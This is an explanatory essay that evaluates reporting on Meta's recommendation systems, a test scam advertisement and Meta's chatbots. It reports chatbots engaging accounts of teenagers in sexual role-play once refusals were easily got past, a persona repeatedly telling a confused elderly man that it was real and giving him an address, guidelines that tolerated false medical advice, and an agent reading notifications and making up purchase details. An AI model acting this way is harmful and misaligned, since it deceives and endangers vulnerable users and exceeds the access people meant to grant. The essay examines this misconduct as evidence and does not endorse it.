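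Later research makes TikTok look less safe than the Journal's comparison might suggest. Xue, Corso and colleagues found minimal differences between what adult and young accounts were shown (*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, 2025). Saffari and Pierri used three accounts for each age in each of three countries (*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, 2026). In France, about 23% of the videos recommended during passive scrolling were harmful at every age from 13 to 40. In Sweden the figure rose from 24% at 13 to 38% at 19, and in Italy from 28% to 49%.

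Saffari and Pierri counted 13 kinds of harm, including gambling and alcohol, and relied on an AI model whose judgments agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers. Their software also scrolled past videos after a second or less, so the accounts never showed an interest in sexual videos. TikTok could have blocked adult creators from teenagers' feeds, as the Journal found, and still shown teenagers plenty of other harmful material. Later research also found problems on Instagram. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) labelled 3,000 videos from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube by hand and found that accounts for 13-year-olds encountered harmful videos more often and sooner than accounts for 18-year-olds. However, with 300 videos per account, the study used only about ten accounts across all three platforms.

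These tests can't show why Instagram recommended a particular video. Its software may have failed to recognise the video as sexual, or recognised it and recommended it anyway. A TikTok engineer said TikTok did better because it had stricter standards for young users and was more willing to block harmless videos by mistake. For Instagram, the most direct evidence was the 2022 internal analysis, which described Meta's automated protections for teenagers as often too weak to work.

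### An advertisement for 10% a week

In 2025 Horwitz used internal documents to decide what to test. He and Engen Tham, a colleague at Reuters, had obtained documents about Meta's advertising business in China, where Meta sells through 11 large agencies that share their accounts with smaller resellers. According to the documents, about 19% of Meta's 2024 revenue from China, or more than $3 billion, came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. According to the reporting republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta also gave ads from the large agencies special protection. When its software flagged one, Meta left it running until a person had reviewed it, which could take days. Consultants hired by Meta, one of whom had posed as a customer, had warned that it was easy to buy access to such accounts.

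Horwitz tested whether an outsider could use this arrangement to run an obviously suspect ad. He made a flimsy website for "Jeff Horwitz Research" and approached three resellers, some of which Meta listed in a directory of "trusted experts". He gave his real name and told them he wanted to run banned cryptocurrency ads. All three agreed, for a sign-up fee of $30 or less and a commission.

The ads showed money raining down on a man at his computer and asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week. That return, compounded weekly for a year, would multiply an investment about 142 times. Meta began approving the ads within 20 minutes. They ran for a week in November and reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, on a planned budget of about $300. Meta's software also offered ten AI-generated variations, including one that promised "a steady weekly income".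 Horwitz declined the variations, partly because Reuters does not allow its reporters to make false statements.

The test showed that this kind of advertisement could get through, and that resellers would help someone who openly intended to break the rules. It is weaker evidence about the special protection, because Meta's software may have flagged the advertisements and left them up for review, or may never have flagged them. In an early test without one of the protected agencies, Horwitz found that Meta shut down flagged advertisements immediately, but that is weak evidence for a comparison. A test of three resellers also cannot show what share of scam advertising gets past Meta. Even Meta's disputed 10.1% revenue estimate is more useful for that question.

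Stone said Meta forbids its Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers. After Reuters presented its evidence, Meta deleted the directory and said it was reviewing the partner programme.

Horwitz's advertising test raised an ethical problem because it showed a misleading offer to thousands of people, whereas the Journal's testers in 2024 had watched Reels and avoided contact with other users. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) recommends telling people the truth after they have interacted with a researcher's fake account. It also describes an advertising study that limited harm by promoting only real jobs. Horwitz could not do the same because his ad had to look like a scam to test whether Meta would stop it.

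Lawyers also cleared the advertisement's words and images, and Horwitz limited the text to his question about large returns. He did not intend to take anyone's money. More than three dozen people inquired, including a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work". Horwitz told them that he was a reporter and that the returns were too good to be true. The thousands who saw the advertisement but did not write to him were not told this. The harm to them was probably slight, because there was nothing to buy, but they had not agreed to take part.

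## Talking to Meta's chatbots and reading their rules, 2025 to 2026

Horwitz's reporting on chatbots began, as the Facebook Files had, with Meta employees who thought the company was ignoring a danger. Meta had built an assistant called Meta AI into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users could also use a tool called AI Studio to make AI personas, which are chatbots with a name, a character and a back story. Staff in several departments warned that these bots could engage in sexual role-play and that Meta was not protecting minors from it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025).

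People familiar with the matter traced the problem to 2023, when contestants at Defcon, a hacker conference, tried to get several companies' chatbots to break their rules. Meta's chatbot was less prone to misbehave than its rivals', but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious, and Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

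A reporter with an account could check these claims, unlike most of what former employees had told Horwitz before 2021.

### Hundreds of test conversations

Over several months from January 2025, the Journal held hundreds of conversations with Meta's bots, varying the scenario and the user's age. Some of the accounts were registered on Instagram to 13-year-olds. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with these accounts, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. Many user-made personas did the same, including some that presented themselves as minors. Bots using the licensed voices of celebrities such as the wrestler and actor John Cena also did so, although Meta had assured the celebrities that it would prevent this.

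Meta AI often refused at first or tried to steer the conversation to something innocent, such as building a snowman. Testers could regularly get past these refusals with little effort.

A tester has more influence over a chatbot than over a video feed, because the tester writes half the conversation and the chatbot responds to what came before. It therefore matters who introduced the sexual content. The Journal reported that the bots sometimes escalated, and that some of the user-made ones tried to steer the conversation towards sex. One persona, presented as a high-school student, used a reporter's biographical details to claim that it was also from Oakland, and proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. The Journal did not say how many of its conversations turned sexual, or how many of those the bot had steered that way.

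Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the use it described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who wanted to spend hours manipulating Meta's products. But Meta's own staff had been red-teaming the bots, deliberately trying to make them misbehave to find their weaknesses. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even if the tester said he was 13.

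The note doesn't refute the complaint that the tests were unrepresentative, because red-teamers also try to cause failures. But other evidence makes romantic conversation look less fringe than the spokesman suggested. People familiar with the work told the Journal that "companionship", often with romantic overtones, was the main way people used AI personas, though they were speaking of users in general, not teenagers.

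After the Journal shared its findings, Meta created a version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers. It also sharply curbed explicit audio in the celebrities' voices. When the Journal tested the bots again shortly before publishing its story in April, Meta AI still often allowed sexual role-play with users who said they were underage. The new restriction probably depended on the birth date on the account, and so missed children who had registered as adults but gave their real age in conversation.

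User-made personas were a separate problem. Zuckerberg had approved barring registered teenagers from them after a long campaign by safety staff, according to employees and documents from the time. Days after the Journal's story, 404 Media reporters got an error page when they tried to open AI Studio from accounts with under-18 birth dates, but their adult accounts still worked, according to *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio*. Adults could also still use a sexualised schoolgirl persona that the Journal had told Meta about in February.

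### One response in 5,000

Meta also estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 over 30 days. The archived text of the Journal's story does not include this estimate, but other accounts of the story do, including Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's celebrity-voiced chatbots allegedly engaged in sexually explicit conversations with minors* and EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. None of them explains how Meta calculated it.

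The figure amounts to one response in 5,000, so 20,000 of a hypothetical 100 million responses would be sexual. The number of teenagers affected depends on how those 20,000 are distributed. Suppose 100,000 teenagers received 1,000 responses each. If no one received more than one sexual response, a fifth of the teenagers would have received one. If the sexual responses came in long role-plays containing 40 each, only 500 teenagers, or 0.5%, would have received any, but each would have had an extended sexual conversation with a chatbot. The second pattern is more likely, because role-play continues from one message to the next.

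The average also includes every answer about homework or football, much as prevalence includes every harmless post. It depends on what Meta counted as sexual and on whether the 30 days came before or after the changes to Meta AI. If Meta relied on registered ages, the average also left out children who had signed up as adults.

Users' complaints cannot supply the missing information. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* reports that Meta had no clear category for complaints about what Meta AI said, and quotes Bejar asking which category a frightened teenager would choose.

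Very different figures came out in court, where New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta over harm to children. The evidence included a report on Meta's own red-teaming, dated 6 June 2025, six weeks after the Journal's story. According to Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, Meta's product failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm.

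Meta's two figures can both be right. The red-teaming results describe what happened when testers tried to cause a failure, while the 0.02% covers all responses to minors. If failures occur only after risky messages, then

overall rate = share of messages that are risky × failure rate on risky messages

If the bot failed on 66.8% of risky messages, and only about three in 10,000 messages were risky, the overall rate would be 0.02%. The average would then be low because teenagers seldom sent such messages, even though the bot handled most of them badly. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two figures cover different periods and kinds of content, and real teenagers probably write milder messages than professional testers do. But it shows why a low average is poor evidence that the safeguards worked.

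### The Content Risk Standards

Horwitz moved to Reuters partway through his project on chatbots and children, which he said had "spanned two employers" (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*). On 14 August 2025 Reuters published two of his stories, both of which The Pulitzer Prizes later republished. One described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved.

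The document set out which chatbot responses staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's products. It listed sample requests with acceptable and unacceptable replies, along with reasons. It allowed bots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A bot could recommend treating advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people were less intelligent than white people. If a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, it could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

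Horwitz explained to Hendrix that "acceptable" marked the point at which Meta would leave the model alone, even if an answer was a little unfortunate. According to the document, acceptable responses were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The label also did not mean that Meta's bots usually gave these replies. But it affects what a model learns, since trainers have no reason to correct a reply that the rules accept.

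Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Stone told Reuters that the company had removed the passages on romance with children after Horwitz asked about them. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said those policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced the policies inconsistently. Meta kept the rules allowing romance with adults and false information, and declined to provide the revised document.

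These passages were not a slip of wording, since somebody had written sample replies, sorted them and explained the result. But mistakes can survive in 200 pages, and the departments that approved the document may not have read every example. If Meta had a stricter policy elsewhere, the people training its bots had contradictory instructions, and the document doesn't show which they followed. Stone's complaint that other leaks gave a selective view has less force here because this document was a set of rules rather than a sample of opinions.

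The rule was still in the document in August, months after Meta had restricted role-play on teenagers' accounts. By then the document was better evidence of what Meta's staff had approved than of what a 13-year-old would encounter when using the chatbot.

### A real user's transcript

Horwitz's other story that day was about an ordinary chatbot user, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York, but would not tell his wife who it was. His family tried all day to keep him at home. That evening, hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

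The day after the fall, his family found his conversation with "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger. Meta itself had created this chatbot persona, as a variant of one it had launched in 2023 with the model Kendall Jenner. The family gave Horwitz the transcript. It was only about a thousand words long, so he could establish whether the man or the chatbot had started each part of the exchange.

Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. According to Horwitz, Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play. He told the bot that he had had a stroke and was confused. The bot professed feelings for him and proposed that they meet. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it replied that it was. It later gave him an address in New York. A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but the bot's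 first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under Billie's name, near a blue check mark like the ones Meta uses to confirm that a profile is authentic.

The transcript is strong evidence of why Wongbandue set out, but his existing confusion and an accidental fall also contributed to his death. Horwitz told Hendrix there was unquestionably "a lot of bad luck". Wongbandue's daughter Julie believes he would probably have stayed at home if the bot had not claimed to be real. She may well be right, but nobody can test it. Meta declined to comment on his death.

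Four months later, a Reuters reporter, evidently Horwitz, talked with Billie and other Meta personas. After some small talk, the bots asked about his love life and routinely offered themselves as romantic partners unless he firmly rejected them. They often suggested meeting in person and assured him they were real. Billie invited him to an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan.

These chats are harder to dismiss as manufactured than the Journal's tests, because the bots brought up romance without any elaborate effort to get around a safeguard. They also make it unlikely that Wongbandue had encountered a rare malfunction. The Content Risk Standards did not restrict bots from claiming to be people or proposing real meetings.

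Still, this does not show that the rules caused the messages. A model trained on human writing might flirt and claim to be a person even if no rule permitted it. To find out, Meta would have to train similar models under different rules and compare them. The rules, the tests and Wongbandue's transcript also do not show how often users receive such messages or how many believe them. Horwitz made a looser argument to Hendrix that a few tragedies are likely when a company gives a product to three billion people.

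Reuters also spent several weeks testing bots that imitated celebrities without their permission. Users had made many of them, but Reuters found that a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Taylor Swift.

### What staff said Zuckerberg had decided

In January 2026 Horwitz reported on internal documents from the New Mexico lawsuit. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents indicated that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the bots could engage in sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an unnamed employee who told a colleague that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off".

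Stone argued on X that the documents contradicted the headline. One recorded Zuckerberg's belief that AI companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with young people. An executive can oppose explicit conversations and still reject parental controls or limits on romance, so this does not quite contradict the headline. But a reader who saw only the headline might think Zuckerberg wanted the bots to talk about sex with children, and the document is evidence against that.

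Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) raises a better objection. The filing contained only employees' claims about what Zuckerberg had decided on parental controls, and a manager who wants to win an argument has a reason to invoke the chief executive. Chakrabarti's memo about the 2020 election had the same weakness. The Journal's sources had also described Zuckerberg as resisting limits on teenagers' access, which a Meta spokesman denied. Several matching accounts are better than one, unless they all go back to the same few product managers. A message from Zuckerberg himself would be much stronger evidence.

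The blog's author added that Meta had released the bots to teenagers, regardless of who made the decision, and that Zuckerberg was responsible for the company. The argument about accountability is sound, but it does not establish what Zuckerberg knew.

### Officials, a Pulitzer and later tests

Government officials responded quickly to Horwitz's stories. In May, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published a letter to Meta that relied on the Journal's tests, and in August Senator Schatz's office (2025) released another that cited the story of Wongbandue's death. The letters show that officials took the reporting seriously, but they do not independently confirm it. The New Mexico case went further by forcing Meta to hand over documents such as the red-teaming report. The state won its jury trial under consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s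 Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The lawsuit also covered sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict was not about chatbots alone.

Meta restricted its products further as the trial approached. Particle's *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters* reports that the company suspended teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide, including for users its software judged to be teenagers, whatever birth date they had given. The general Meta AI assistant remained available to them. In July 2026 Meta introduced alerts for parents whose children discussed suicide or self-harm with the assistant, according to Hutchinson's *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that by October parents could also see the topics of their children's chats, though not the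 conversations.

Horwitz and Tham won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting in May 2026 for their coverage of scams and chatbots. In Reuters' own report on the award, *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations*, Ax (2026) wrote that Horwitz had created an account for a fictitious 14-year-old to show the effect of letting bots engage in romantic role-play with minors. Ax did not name the story that used the account, and the winning stories do not describe one like it. The Journal had tested a bot while posing as a 14-year-old girl before Horwitz joined Reuters. Without a transcript or a date, the reported test adds little to the evidence from the Journal's tests.

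Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, also tested Meta AI and found problems beyond romance. It rated the bot "unacceptably risky" for teenagers and found that it sometimes failed to offer crisis resources even when a teenager explicitly described self-harm.

Meta has itself used a method much like the one it dismissed as hypothetical. According to a WIRED investigation recounted in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026), hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex.

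By November 2026, Meta employees were also reporting problems they had while using Muse, the company's newest AI product. Muse is an agent that can act on a user's behalf, and it had been downloaded more than 10 million times since September. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts about it. One employee, who normally used Muse for fishing weather and tides, received two bank balances and feared they were somebody else's. Another got a reminder to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones, which would explain the reminder. Muse had also made up information about purchases, so an employee could not tell from his own screen whether the bank balances were a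 stranger's or invented.
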